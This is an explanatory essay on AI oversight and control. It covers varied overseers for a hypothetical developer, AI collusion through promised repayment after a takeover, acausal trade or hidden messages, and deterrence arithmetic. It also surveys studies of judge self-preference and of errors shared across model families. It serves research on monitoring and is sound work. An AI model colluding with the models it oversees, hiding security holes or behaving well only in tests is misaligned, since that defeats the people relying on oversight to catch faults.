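The assignment is the easiest thing to vary. Magma can ask one overseer for the best available argument that the trained model is being deceptive, and ask another whether the model is being deceptive. The argument is useful if people can judge it, and if they can't, they still have the second overseer's answer.

Magma can also vary the penalties, so that one overseer loses more points for a false alarm and another loses more for missing a fault that Magma finds some other way. An overseer that loses 9 points for a false alarm and 1 for a missed fault does best to object only when it is more than 90% sure that something is wrong. With the penalties swapped, it does best to object whenever it is more than 10% sure. If only the second overseer objects to the login program, Magma learns that there is some reason for suspicion, but not a strong one.

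In *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, a later post on his blog Cold Takes, Karnofsky explains why such rewards might expose faults. A model with a hidden goal might discover a security hole and save it until it could be useful. An overseer trained only to find and patch holes would score very badly if it did the same. If several overseers compete to find what the others missed, one that keeps quiet gives up reward and can't be sure that another won't report the hole anyway.

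The overseers can also differ in capability, with some larger or running on more computing power. Some might read the trained model's internal activity while others see only its output. Magma could also leave random facts out of an overseer's knowledge or disable random parts of its network. Karnofsky thinks overseers with such uneven awareness of their situation would struggle to coordinate a deception. But an overseer that never learned about the old bug report might also miss the fault in the login program.

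Magma could deliberately limit other overseers by making them myopic, restricting them to a narrow problem, or rewarding them for plans that look good to people instead of for results, so that they gain nothing by tampering with the results. It could also use a weaker model that it has good reason to believe is aligned, to help check a stronger one that it trusts less.

The last kind of variation is meant to produce differences that Magma can't specify in advance. Magma would train the same model several times from different random starting weights, then look for versions that agree on well-understood cases but disagree where the best answer is unclear. Karnofsky suggests that these versions might have different goals, or divide the world into different concepts. This is speculative, and each version would mean paying for a full training run. The versions would also share a design, data and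 rewards, any of which could lead them all to the same bad goal.

### Repayment after a takeover

Varying how overseers are trained is partly a defence against what Karnofsky calls advanced collusion. Suppose the trained model proposes a plan that would end with AIs in control of the world, and Magma asks a group of critics to review it. One critic realises where the plan leads, and that the AIs in charge could later reward its silence, for example by rebuilding it after a shutdown. It therefore gives up the reward it could earn now by exposing the plan.

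A weaker critic may miss both the danger and the chance of being repaid for staying silent. The trained model is relying on every critic that notices the danger to notice the chance of repayment too. Magma needs critics that notice the danger and report it anyway, either because they have short horizons or because they are reliably aligned. The trained model would then have to deceive those critics, or make it hard for people to tell whether their criticisms were valid.

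Karnofsky describes three ways in which a critic might come to expect repayment:

- The AIs share a goal, so that a takeover is itself the repayment.
- They exchange hidden messages and make commitments, which they might verify by inspecting each other's internal workings. Giving each AI only partial access to the others would make this harder.
- They engage in acausal trade, which is cooperation between agents that can't communicate but reason about what the other would do. For example, a critic might suspect that other AIs are simulating it to find out whether it cooperates.

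An AI that had taken over would no longer need the overseer, so it might not reward it. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) argues that the reward would take only a tiny fraction of the AI's resources, so an overseer might expect one even without an explicit offer. The post also discusses a free-rider problem among the separate actions of a single AI, where each action serves only its own reward. If every participant in a takeover receives the full reward but bears its own risk of getting caught, each is tempted to leave the risky part to others. Overseers would face the same temptation. The winners could instead reward each participant according to its contribution, but they might judge the contributions badly.

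Redwood Research suggests that developers delete the record of each monitoring session so that nobody can later reward the overseer for that session. The developer could still correct an overseer's mistakes by running it again on the same case. It's unclear how much deleting the records would help, because an AI that gained control might find other ways to reward the overseer that take more resources.

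A model might also collude with a later one, by behaving well in a test in the hope that people will deploy a similar model that will reward it. To expose such a model, Karnofsky would place it in a virtual world that it could take over. Magma would promise to spend $10 million running that world and then shut the model down, whatever it did. A model that wants control could get some immediately by taking over the world, whereas if it behaved well, it could only hope that a distant successor would reward it.

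Eli Lifland, who co-wrote a long reply to the plan with Charlotte Siegmann, doubts that this would work on very advanced AIs and would like to see an expected-value argument for it. Such an argument could support the idea or count against it. If the model values a real takeover a million times as much as control of the virtual world, it should give up the virtual world for any chance above one in a million of getting a real takeover in return.

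### Reward for itself or for AIs in general

A critic's goals affect whether future repayment tempts it. Karnofsky distinguishes indexical goals, which are about the model itself (such as personally controlling many paperclips), from non-indexical goals, which are about the world (such as there being many paperclips). A model with the non-indexical goal might give up nearly all its reward, and even accept being shut down, if that led to more paperclips later. A model with the indexical goal may do best by earning whatever reward is available now if Magma is going to replace it anyway.

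The same distinction applies to reward. An overseer that wants only its own reward has a good reason to report the trained model, even if the two are copies. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026) predicts that one instance of such a model "would happily rat out another". The overseer could lose reward by hiding the other instance's misbehaviour, because the case might be part of the overseer's own training, and it would gain nothing. If this is right, a selfish copy could be a safer overseer than a separately trained model that wants AIs in general to do well.

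Karnofsky suggests that all powerful AIs might come to want a high total reward for all AI systems, and separate training doesn't rule this out. As long as a model's actions affect only its own reward, wanting that reward and wanting reward for every AI lead to the same behaviour, so training doesn't favour one over the other. Magma could give its overseers different penalties, knowledge and starting weights, and each might still learn to want reward for every AI, because all of them learned from rewards. They would then have a reason to support a takeover even if they had never exchanged messages or promises.

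Even a selfish overseer has no incentive to report an attack so subtle that people wouldn't recognise it as one, since the report would earn it nothing. Redwood Research also describes models whose main goal is to stay in use. Such a model might protect a copy of itself, because the developer could respond to a report by withdrawing both. Separate weights would help here, since the developer could withdraw the trained model and keep the overseer.

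Selfish goals may not last either, since an overseer that starts with one could later acquire a shared goal. Redwood Research worries that a single instance could adopt an ambitious long-term goal, perhaps by chance or because someone gave it a very ambitious task, and spread it through shared memory files or messages. Unlike a desire for immediate reward, a long-term goal gives an instance a reason to recruit others. Limiting communication between overseers and the trained model would make such a goal less likely to spread to overseers.

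### Who settles a dispute

More varied overseers disagree more often, and Karnofsky admits they will raise more false alarms. When an overseer accuses the trained model of deception and the model denies it, a person has to decide which to believe. Cold Takes compares this person to an eight-year-old listening to one adult accuse another of lying. People can test a claim that a certain input makes the model misbehave, but other disputes may be too hard for them to follow, or an AI may win with arguments that persuade people whether or not they are true.

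Karnofsky would rely partly on overseers whose warnings are usually right. These might be models that Magma has good reason to trust, or models that are much more capable than the one they check and have learned to report only serious problems. A single warning from one of these could be enough to act on. With less reliable overseers, Magma could count the warnings and take more care as the number rises. He adds that if people are overwhelmed by disputes they can't settle, this is at least good evidence of serious misalignment. That claim seems too strong, because an overseer that is penalized heavily for missing faults will also object to sound programs.

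Lifland and Siegmann are more pessimistic about settling disputes. They point out that the mathematical case for debate assumes a judge who reasons perfectly, and that human debates don't reliably favour the truth. In one experiment, AI critiques helped people find more flaws in summaries, but Lifland and Siegmann saw no evidence that the critiques also helped people tell better summaries from worse ones. Google DeepMind's later debate training kept a weak AI judge reliable for longer, but only on maths problems.

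*Response to Holden's alignment plan* (2022) objects more broadly that human institutions already use checks and balances, limit what their members may do, and try to understand people's motives, yet together still develop technologies that threaten humanity. The post calls for a theory of what makes a system trustworthy before anyone applies the same tools to AI. But auditors can be good at catching fraud even if the world is badly governed, and Magma needs its overseers only for a similarly narrow task.

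Karnofsky also worries that checks that work on today's models might fail once models can do and see much that people can't. He thinks a single period of successful coordination might be enough for AIs to corrupt their own training.

### How much detection deters

Karnofsky doesn't think the checks need to be airtight. He argues that "even a small increase" in the chance of catching deception could greatly reduce what a model gains from it. He also suggests especially large penalties for bad behaviour that is hard to detect. Lifland and Siegmann reply that a small chance of detection is not enough by itself. Their argument starts from the average reward for a bad act:

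average reward = P(detection) × penalty + P(no detection) × reward

Suppose an undetected bad act earns 1, as does a good act that the overseers don't mistake for a bad one. A penalty of −1 makes the bad act worthless on average if the overseers detect it half the time. At 5% detection, the bad act still earns 0.9, and the penalty has to be −19 to bring this down to zero. Good acts then become risky too, because overseers sometimes punish them by mistake:

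| Act | Chance of punishment | Penalty | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 50% | −1 | 0 |
| Bad | 5% | −1 | 0.9 |
| Bad | 5% | −19 | 0 |
| Good | 2% | −19 | 0.6 |
| Good | 10% | −19 | −1 |

If the overseers wrongly punish 10% of good acts, the model gets more reward on average for doing nothing than for doing useful work. It even gets more for the bad act than for the good one, because the overseers punish the bad act less often, and a larger penalty would increase the difference.

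Raising the detection rate from 5% to 10% helps in this example because it reduces the necessary penalty from −19 to −9. Good acts then earn 0.8 on average if the overseers wrongly punish 2% of them, but nothing if the additional overseers raise that rate to 10%. Whether more varied overseers improve deterrence therefore depends on how many false alarms they add.

The calculation's standard is also demanding, because a bad act must earn nothing on average. If honest work earned as much as undetected cheating, a model would do better by being honest whenever the overseers punished bad acts more often than good ones. But cheating is most tempting on tasks where honest work often fails. If an honest attempt earned only 0.5 on average, cheating with a 5% chance of detection and a penalty of −1 would still earn 0.4 more.

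Lifland and Siegmann raise two further problems. Magma might set the penalty at −1 because it believes it detects half of all bad acts of some kind, when it really detects 5%. A model that knew this would not be deterred. The model may also not care about reward, in which case no penalty would work. A model that would accept being shut down for the sake of a later takeover could also accept a penalty of −19.

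Detection can still be valuable when it doesn't deter deception. If an audit finds deception, Karnofsky thinks Magma should usually conclude that its methods are failing, look for better ones and warn others, rather than just punish the model and carry on. If a scheme needed 20 separate bad acts, each with an independent 5% chance of detection, there would be only a 36% chance that none were detected. But people would have to recognise the warning as genuine, which again depends on the rate of false alarms.

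### Which differences make collusion harder

Lifland and Siegmann also consider which differences between AIs would make collusion less likely. One is the scale of their goals, since AIs that care only about the near future, or only about themselves, have less reason to give up reward now for a later benefit. Another is design, because AIs with very different abilities, architectures and incentives should be worse at predicting one another, and so less able to find an arrangement that benefits them all.

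They also favour unrelated goals, which they think could arise because people specify different objectives for different systems. One AI's goal might be to maximise the number of financial transactions, and another's to press the button that merges changes on a code-sharing site. Neither would gain much from the other's success, so neither should be willing to sacrifice much for it. But unrelated goals would not prevent a bargain like the one between Yudkowsky's staple-maker and its checker.

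Among other measures, Lifland and Siegmann suggest dividing a fixed reward among the overseers according to how many flaws each finds. Suppose two overseers know of the same five flaws, and Magma counts every report, including duplicates. Each receives half the reward whether both report all five flaws or both report only one, so they lose nothing by both withholding four. If one reports all five while the other reports only one, the first receives five sixths of the reward, so each has a reason to defect. But as in debate, the scheme fails if each expects the other to make the same choice.

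Lifland and Siegmann therefore separate cases by how AIs might reason about one another. If AIs are selfish and consider only what their own choices cause, several measures could help, including myopia, fewer channels of communication, and a commitment to shut the AIs down after each interaction. If AIs care about the world at large and treat their own choices as evidence of what *similar* AIs will do, the only measure they list is making the AIs different. If AIs treat their choices as evidence of what *all* AIs will do, they see no promising measure that wouldn't also limit the AIs' capabilities.

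The two disagree about whether AIs would reason causally or evidentially. Most of the language models in Kundu and colleagues' games behaved in a way closest to the case where making AIs different should help, but an overseer would also have to believe that it was different from the AI it oversees.

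## Judges that favour models similar to themselves

Lifland and Siegmann want AIs to differ to make it harder for them to predict and cooperate with one another. Similarity can also distort an overseer's verdicts even without cooperation. A language model that grades models' answers, usually called a judge, may overrate answers that resemble its own. Researchers call it self-preference when a judge overrates its own answers.

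Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, tested whether judges favour their own text because they recognise it. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 summarised news articles. The researchers then showed each model one of its own summaries and one by another model or a person, and asked in separate prompts which was better and which it had written. All three models tended to favour their own summaries, and GPT-4 could tell its own from the others with 73.5% accuracy. After training on examples from 500 articles, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 reached over 90%. The better a model was at recognising its own text, the more it favoured that text. On one of the two sets of articles, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 switched their preference to the other summary when the researchers labelled it as the model's own.

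This looked like favouritism. But there is no answer key for summaries, so some of the preference may have been deserved.

### Deserved and undeserved preference

*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes legitimate from harmful self-preference by using maths, coding and factual questions with checkable answers. Eleven judges compared their own answers with those of seven other models. A judge's preference for its own answer is legitimate if that answer is right and the other is wrong, and harmful if the reverse is true.

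On maths problems where only one of the two answers was right, the largest judge, Qwen2.5-72B, was correct about 97% of the times it preferred its own answer. But when its own answer was wrong, it still preferred it 86% of the time. Both figures can be true because its own answers were rarely wrong. Suppose its answer is right in 96 of 100 comparisons, and it prefers its own in all 96 and in 86% of the other four. About 97% of its preferences for itself are then correct. But an overseer's job is to catch the errors in the other four, and this judge would miss most of them.

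Even the 86% may not be favouritism, because a judge that couldn't solve a problem is likely to be bad at judging anyone's answer to it. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds a control that replaces the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. If the judge is just as likely to prefer that answer, its mistake has nothing to do with who wrote it.

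They repeated four earlier studies with this control, using 37,448 comparisons, and only 10.4% of the measured self-preference remained. About half of the experiments no longer showed a significant bias. GPT-4 was less likely to favour its own inferior news summary than another model's, by 18 percentage points on one set of articles and 23 on the other. But some larger models kept a clear bias. When Qwen2.5-72B was the judge, its own wrong maths answers had a 54% chance of beating a right one, compared with 34% for other models' wrong answers, though this result is based on only 20 problems.

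Chen and colleagues also found that judges showed less harmful self-preference if they reasoned before giving a verdict. But with the control in place, Roytburg and colleagues found that reasoning helped inconsistently and seemed to make Qwen models worse.

Precise grading criteria don't remove the problem either. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) had twelve judges decide whether answers met criteria that a program could check, such as containing no commas or passing a particular software test. On the software tests, GPT-5 was the most accurate judge, with 97% of its verdicts correct, yet it wrongly passed its own failures 20 times as often as those of unrelated models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so 1.8 times as often. Part of this difference may arise because a model that misread the task when writing the code misreads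 it again when checking. On the simpler instructions, only two of the twelve judges showed a statistically significant bias.

Other recent tests found little or no self-preference. *The Quiet Bundling* reports that coding agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 did not rate their own company's code more favourably. Anthropic tested whether Claude models scored transcripts higher when told that Claude had written them. According to *Section 4b*, an online summary of the results, the difference was under 0.2 points on a ten-point scale for Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6. This is reassuring about authorship labels, but Khullar and colleagues found that telling a model it wrote something has little effect anyway. A judge could still favour text whose style it recognises or whose conclusions it shares.

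A developer can easily avoid a judge's bias towards its own answers by choosing a different model as the judge, but that judge may still favour other models in its own family. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT and Claude judges gave higher scores to other models in their own families, even after allowing for the quality of the answers, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. Because family names are only a rough guide to how similar two models are, a developer choosing an overseer would want to measure similarity directly.

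### A measure of similarity

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measure it by comparing two models' answers to the same questions. Simply counting how often the models agree would be misleading, because two accurate models agree often just by being right. The measure therefore subtracts the agreement that their accuracy alone would produce:

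similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two models each answer 80% of a set of two-option questions correctly. If their mistakes were independent, both would be right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the questions and both wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so they would be expected to agree on 68%. If they actually agree on 84%, their similarity is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5, and they share 12 mistakes per 100 questions instead of the expected four. A similarity of 0 means they agree as often as independent models would, and a negative value means they agree less often.

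This two-option version already existed under the name error consistency. Goel and colleagues extended it and called the result CAPA (Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement). With more than two options, CAPA counts models that choose different wrong answers as disagreeing. It also uses the probability a model gives each option, instead of only its top choice. Two models that give an option 51% and 49% are nearly identical, even though their top choices may differ.

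### Higher scores for similar models

Goel and colleagues used 8,707 difficult exam questions across 14 subjects to test whether judges favour models similar to themselves. Each of 39 models answered every question twice, once by choosing from a list and once in its own words. The multiple-choice answers gave each model's accuracy and its similarity to each judge. Nine judges from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral families then marked the free-text answers right or wrong without an answer key.

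Judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84 between score and similarity. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the smaller Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct but only 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, even though Llama had scored higher on the multiple-choice version, with 51% to Qwen2.5-7B's 41%.

Some of that correlation comes from accuracy, because a capable judge tends to be more similar to capable models, which also deserve higher scores. Goel and colleagues calculated partial correlations, which measure how closely score and similarity are related after removing the effect of accuracy from both. These ranged from 0.35 for Llama-3.3-70B to 0.65 for Llama-3.1-8B and the two Gemma judges, so similarity accounted for about 12% to 42% of the variation in scores that accuracy left unexplained. All nine results were statistically significant, and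 the effect was generally larger for small judges.

Goel and colleagues call this affinity bias, after the tendency of human interviewers to prefer candidates like themselves. But a judge could produce the same pattern without preferring similar models. Suppose a judge with 80% accuracy marks an answer right whenever it matches the judge's own. In the two-option example, it would give the similar model a score of 84% and an equally accurate model with independent mistakes a score of 68%, a gap due entirely to the mistakes the judge shares with the similar model.

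The experiment doesn't show how much of the bias comes from shared mistakes and how much from, say, a familiar style. Goel and colleagues also say that they found only a correlation. Showing a cause would require making a model less similar to a judge without making it less capable, and nobody has a good way to do that. Similarity on exam questions may also be a poor guide to whether two models would overlook the same fault in a login program.

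Combining several judges can reduce the bias. Pombal and colleagues took a majority vote among the largest judges from each of five model families, which lowered self-preference without eliminating it. Most of the improvement came from including accurate judges, and less from the variety of families.

### Learning from a different supervisor

Goel and colleagues' second result concerns training. They used a setup known as weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a small model that has already learned a task labels examples, and a larger model trains on those labels. The larger model often ends up more accurate than its supervisor. The researchers tried 12 pairs of models on 15 language tasks, with these average results:

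| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Strong model before training | 75.1% |
| Weak supervisor | 79.2% |
| Strong model trained on the supervisor's labels | 82.5% |
| Strong model trained on correct labels | 86.3% |

The usual explanation is that the labels draw out knowledge the strong model already has. In that case, training on correct labels should give the best possible result. But the supervisor correctly answered some questions that the strong model missed even after training on correct labels. When trained on the supervisor's labels instead, the strong model got 42.2% of those questions right, which Goel and colleagues attribute to knowledge it picked up from the supervisor. If the strong model could combine everything the two models knew, its accuracy would reach 89.2%.

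The strong model gained more on tasks where its supervisor was less similar to it. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, or −0.35 after allowing for the difference in accuracy between the two models. The smaller correlation is the fairer guide to how much dissimilarity itself helps, and it is modest. A copy of the trained model can help with the informed oversight problem because it shares the model's knowledge, but for the same reason the model can learn little from it. In Dash and colleagues' experiment, for example, a model learned nothing from a frozen copy of itself.

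### Disguising the author

Training a different overseer is expensive, so researchers have looked for cheaper kinds of separation. One is to edit the answers so that the judge can't recognise its own. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (Mahbub and Feng, 2025) tested this on questions about long stories and articles. Each judge saw its own answer and another model's, both with reasons, and had to pick the correct one. The paper tested for harmful self-preference by measuring how often the judge picked the other model's answer when its own was wrong.

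The lightest edit replaced two words in the judge's answer with synonyms. This made judges less likely to recognise their own answers and to favour them wrongly. When their own answer was wrong, four additional judges chose correctly 3 to 7 percentage points more often after the edit. Mistral-Small-24B improved most, from 26.8% to 33.5%. Three of the four still chose their own wrong answer about two thirds of the time.

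To check whether the edit worked just by making the judge's answer worse, Mahbub and Feng showed the same edited answers to judges that had written neither answer. Those judges changed their preferences much less, and human raters found no difference in quality. The edit did lower overall accuracy for three of nine judges, by 2.8 points for DeepSeek-V3.

Rewriting code in a different style, without changing what it did, had a similar but uneven effect. It raised Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy from 23% to 55% when the model compared its own faulty code with working code from GPT-3.5, but accuracy stayed at 13% when the working code came from Phi-3.5 Mini.

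Mahbub and Feng also had the judge rewrite its competitor's answer, so that both answers were in the judge's style. They expected this thorough paraphrase to work even better, but harmful self-preference increased. With no difference in style to go on, the judge chose the answer it agreed with, which was usually the one it had given. They call this shared belief, and they don't think any disguise can remove it, because a judge has to rely on what it believes.

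Roytburg and colleagues' control suggests that much of the bias the edits were meant to fix was not self-preference. When they repeated this experiment with three judges, two showed no bias beyond the control. The third, Llama-4-Scout, favoured its own wrong answers 6.5 points more than other models' wrong answers.

### Judging in a fresh conversation

Another simple step is to judge the work in a fresh conversation, which Khullar and colleagues found makes models better at telling working code from broken code. Developers can easily miss the loss of accuracy in the original conversation. When Claude Sonnet 4 judged GPT-5's code, presented as if Claude had written it in an earlier turn, it scored 0.99, where 0.5 is guessing. GPT-5 scored only 0.92 on code it had actually written in an earlier turn. A developer who tests a monitor only on a fixed set of other models' code would therefore overestimate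 how well it works.

The effect can be large in individual cases. In a simulation where an AI leaked confidential documents by email, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the leak's risk 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh conversation but 0 in the original one. Letting a model reason more didn't consistently reduce the effect.

A fresh conversation may be less useful for finding specific errors. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, planted 150 errors in 30 programs, documents and scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6, and had the same model review them. The score, known as F1, combines the share of errors found with the share of reported errors that were real:

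| Review | F1 score |
|---|---|
| Fresh conversation | 28.6% |
| Once in the original conversation | 27.1% |
| Twice in the original conversation | 21.7% |

The fresh review was clearly better than a second look in the original conversation, but not significantly better than a single look. Song first reported an advantage over the single look too, but withdrew that claim after finding that one set of results couldn't be verified. The errors were planted, so the test is weak evidence about mistakes the model made itself. Even in a fresh conversation, the model found only 27% of the planted errors.

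A model can also judge its own work too harshly. *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026) compared a model that reviewed its own answers with a reviewer from another family. The self-reviewer caught more errors but rejected 35% of the correct answers. It made 6.6 rejections for each useful correction, compared with 2.3 for the outside reviewer, and only the outside reviewer significantly improved accuracy. This may be due to the reviewer's capability, as the paper's title suggests, so the result doesn't show that using a different family helped.

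### How faults get through without collusion

A judge with self-preference may approve a faulty login program because it missed the fault, so its approval is not necessarily collusion. It may have learned the same mistake as the trained model about how a routine works. Or it may have learned that the routine can fail, but check the code less carefully because the code is familiar.

A fault the judge overlooks reaches the company whether the judge is colluding or honestly biased. If the developer also trains the model on the judge's scores, the model could learn to exploit even an honest judge's bias by producing whatever the judge overrates.

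Self-recognition could also make deliberate collusion easier. An overseer trying to protect only copies of itself would need to know which work came from a copy. Small edits by an unrelated model might make that harder, but the judges in Mahbub and Feng's experiments could often still recognise their own answers afterwards.

Bias and collusion would both lead a judge to miss faults mainly in its own code, so this pattern can't distinguish them. A developer might try to tell them apart by demonstrating a fault the judge missed. An honest judge that sees a malformed username get into the company's systems should change its verdict and look for the same fault in other programs. But a colluding judge could also admit to a fault that people have already seen, then go on hiding others. Khullar and colleagues conclude from their results that failures that look like collusion can occur in models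 that aren't scheming, so finding them may not be decisive evidence of a scheme.

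## Errors shared by models from different families

A developer worried about a judge's bias towards its own model family can choose an overseer from a different family. The new overseer may repeat fewer of the trained model's mistakes, but it may also make more mistakes of its own. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) measured the net result of these two effects. They studied false agreement, where two models accept the same false claim. In the login example, the claim might be that the program rejects every malformed username. If the trained model and the overseer both accept it, comparing their answers will not reveal the error.

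The experiment used 15 models with downloadable weights from five families: Gemma, GPT-J, Llama, OLMo and Qwen. The smallest had 1.7 billion weights and the largest 405 billion. The claims came from five datasets and included simple facts, popular misconceptions, and statements about a written passage or a film review. Each model judged the claims separately, and the researchers compared the models in pairs.

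The researchers measured each model's verdict on a claim in two ways. One was the probability the model gave to answering "yes" when asked if the claim was true. The other was a probe, trained on labelled claims, that read the verdict from the model's internal activity. They tried a mass-mean probe, which compares the activity with the averages for true and false claims, and a logistic probe, which learns the boundary that best separates true claims from false ones.

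### What false agreement depends on

Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the shares of false claims that the two models accept, and let *ρ* be the correlation between their errors. Then:

false agreement = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

The product *p*₁*p*₂ is how often both models would be wrong about the same claim if their errors were unrelated. The remaining term is the additional overlap from the models' tendency to be wrong about the same claims. The correlation *ρ* is 0 if one model's error gives no information about whether the other is wrong too, and 1 if they are wrong about exactly the same claims. Multiplying by the square root converts this correlation into a fraction of claims. The square root is small when either model is rarely wrong, because the two models can then have few errors in common.

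Suppose the trained model and an overseer from its own family each accept 20% of false claims, and their errors have a correlation of 0.36. If their errors were independent, both would accept the same false claim 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time. The correlation adds 0.36 times the product of their standard deviations, or 0.36 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 5.8%, for a total of 9.8%. An equally accurate overseer from another family might lower the correlation to 0.26, which cuts the total to 8.2%. But if that overseer accepts 25% of false claims, the total rises to 9.5%, and at 26% it is back to 9.8%.

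The developer could do just as well by keeping an overseer from the same family and improving it. If the overseer accepted 15% of false claims and the correlation stayed at 0.36, false agreement would fall to 8.1%.

The error rates of two models, *p*₁ and *p*₂, often put only loose limits on false agreement, the share of false claims that both models accept. False agreement can't exceed the lower of the two rates, and it can't be less than *p*₁ + *p*₂ − 1 when that number is positive. If one model accepts 10% of false claims and the other 5%, false agreement would be 0.5% if their errors were independent, but it could be as high as 5%.

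### Pairs within and across families

Averaged over all pairs and datasets, the probes gave these results:

| Probe | Pair | Error correlation | False agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass-mean | Same family | 0.36 | 9.8% |
| Mass-mean | Different families | 0.26 | 8.9% |
| Logistic | Same family | 0.42 | 8.4% |
| Logistic | Different families | 0.35 | 8.9% |

Choosing a model from a different family lowered the error correlation with both types of probe. But false agreement fell by less than one percentage point with mass-mean probes and rose slightly with logistic probes.

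Part of the reason is that two of the families contained only one model each, so those models, which were less accurate than average, could appear only in cross-family pairs. When Gorbett and colleagues left them out, false agreement with logistic probes was 8.4% both within and across families. With mass-mean probes, the difference of about one point remained, but it was no longer statistically significant when they compared only models of similar size.

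Individual pairs differed much more than this, with false agreement ranging from 0.5% to 29%. The pair with the least correlated errors was made up of less accurate models, so its false agreement on simple facts was 4.9%, compared with 0.6% for the best pair. A developer would do better to measure both accuracy and shared errors for the particular models it is considering, on claims like those the overseer will have to judge.

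Reading a model's internals helped more than changing its family. To make the comparison fair, the researchers adjusted the models' answers to accept as many claims as the mass-mean probes did. False agreement was then 13.3% for the answers and 9.1% for the probes. Almost all of this gain came from the probes' higher accuracy, since their errors were at least as correlated as those of the answers. The comparison still favours the probes somewhat, because only the probes learned from labelled claims.

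### A lower bound without an answer key

These figures depend on knowing which claims are false. An overseer is most useful when nobody knows this, so Gorbett and colleagues looked for a measure that doesn't require it. They paired each claim with its opposite, such as "the program rejects every malformed username" and "the program lets in at least one malformed username". Exactly one of the two must be true, so if two models both accept both claims, they have accepted the same false one. The share of pairs on which this happens is a minimum for how often the two models agree on a false claim.

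Suppose two models judge 100 pairs of claims, each with one true claim and one false claim, and both models accept the false claim in ten pairs. In six of those ten, both models also accept the true claim. The rate of false agreement is 10%, but a developer without an answer key can be sure only that it is at least 6%, because two models that accept both claims in a pair must agree on a false one.

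In the remaining four pairs, at least one model accepts the false claim and rejects the true one. When both models do this, their answers are consistent and look the same as if both were right. Gorbett and colleagues call this a shared flip and prove that, without further assumptions, no statistic based on the verdicts alone can detect it.

The lower bound therefore works best on models that contradict themselves, and many did because they said yes too readily. It accounted for 71% to 98% of false agreement in the models' own answers, depending on the dataset, but only 30% to 78% once the researchers corrected for this tendency. On questions about written passages, it accounted for only 5% of the false agreement between mass-mean probes, while shared flips made up 73%. Training an overseer to be consistent may remove the evidence of its mistakes without correcting them.

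The researchers also trained a detector to pick out the false claims among those both probes had accepted. It scored 0.82 on familiar kinds of claims, where 0.5 is chance, but only about 0.65 on a dataset it hadn't seen. Adding the second model's activity didn't help, since a detector that read only the better of the two models did at least as well. A more accurate truth probe did better still. Performance depended on how well the detector could read one model, which suggests that the shared errors leave no extra signal that can be found only by reading both.

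### Why different families make the same mistakes

Models from different developers are often wrong in the same way. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one leaderboard, against a third by chance, and 42% of the time on the other, against about 13% by chance.

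Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, regardless of developer. On the first leaderboard, agreement on wrong answers was about 2 points higher when two models had the same developer, and about 13 points higher when both were one standard deviation more accurate than average. Company and design mattered more on the second leaderboard. Goel and colleagues also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, so an overseer's independence may decline as developers improve it.

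Choosing models from different companies also doesn't guarantee that their errors will differ. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two models.

Adding more families to a panel of judges helps less than one would expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. A standard formula converts the average correlation between judges' errors, *r*, into an equivalent number of independent judges:

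effective judges = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

Nine judges with an average correlation of 0.39 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could never raise that number above 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions, whereas independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on less than one. When the panel was unanimous, it was still wrong about 9% of the time.

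Comparing models two at a time can understate how often they all fail together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) examined 67 models and found that, on open-ended maths, coding and science questions, all of them failed together 2.5 to 8.3 times as often as their pairwise correlations implied. When the science questions were multiple choice, at least one model was nearly always right. An overseer that describes a program's faults in its own words is doing something closer to answering an open-ended question.

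In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues had models propose quotations for and against a claim, while another model, the auditor, decided what each quotation established. Using an auditor from a different family did not make the system's verdicts more accurate, and their errors remained just as strongly correlated with those of a single judge that read the same evidence.

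### Programs written separately

Engineers faced the same problem long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. The method relies on the versions failing independently. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption with 27 students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

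Each student wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Every program had to pass 200 tests, and the researchers then ran them all on one million random cases. Six programs never failed, and all the others were right more than 99% of the time. But two or more failed together on 1,255 cases, about ten times the 126 or so expected if the failures had been independent. Eight programs failed at once on two of the cases.

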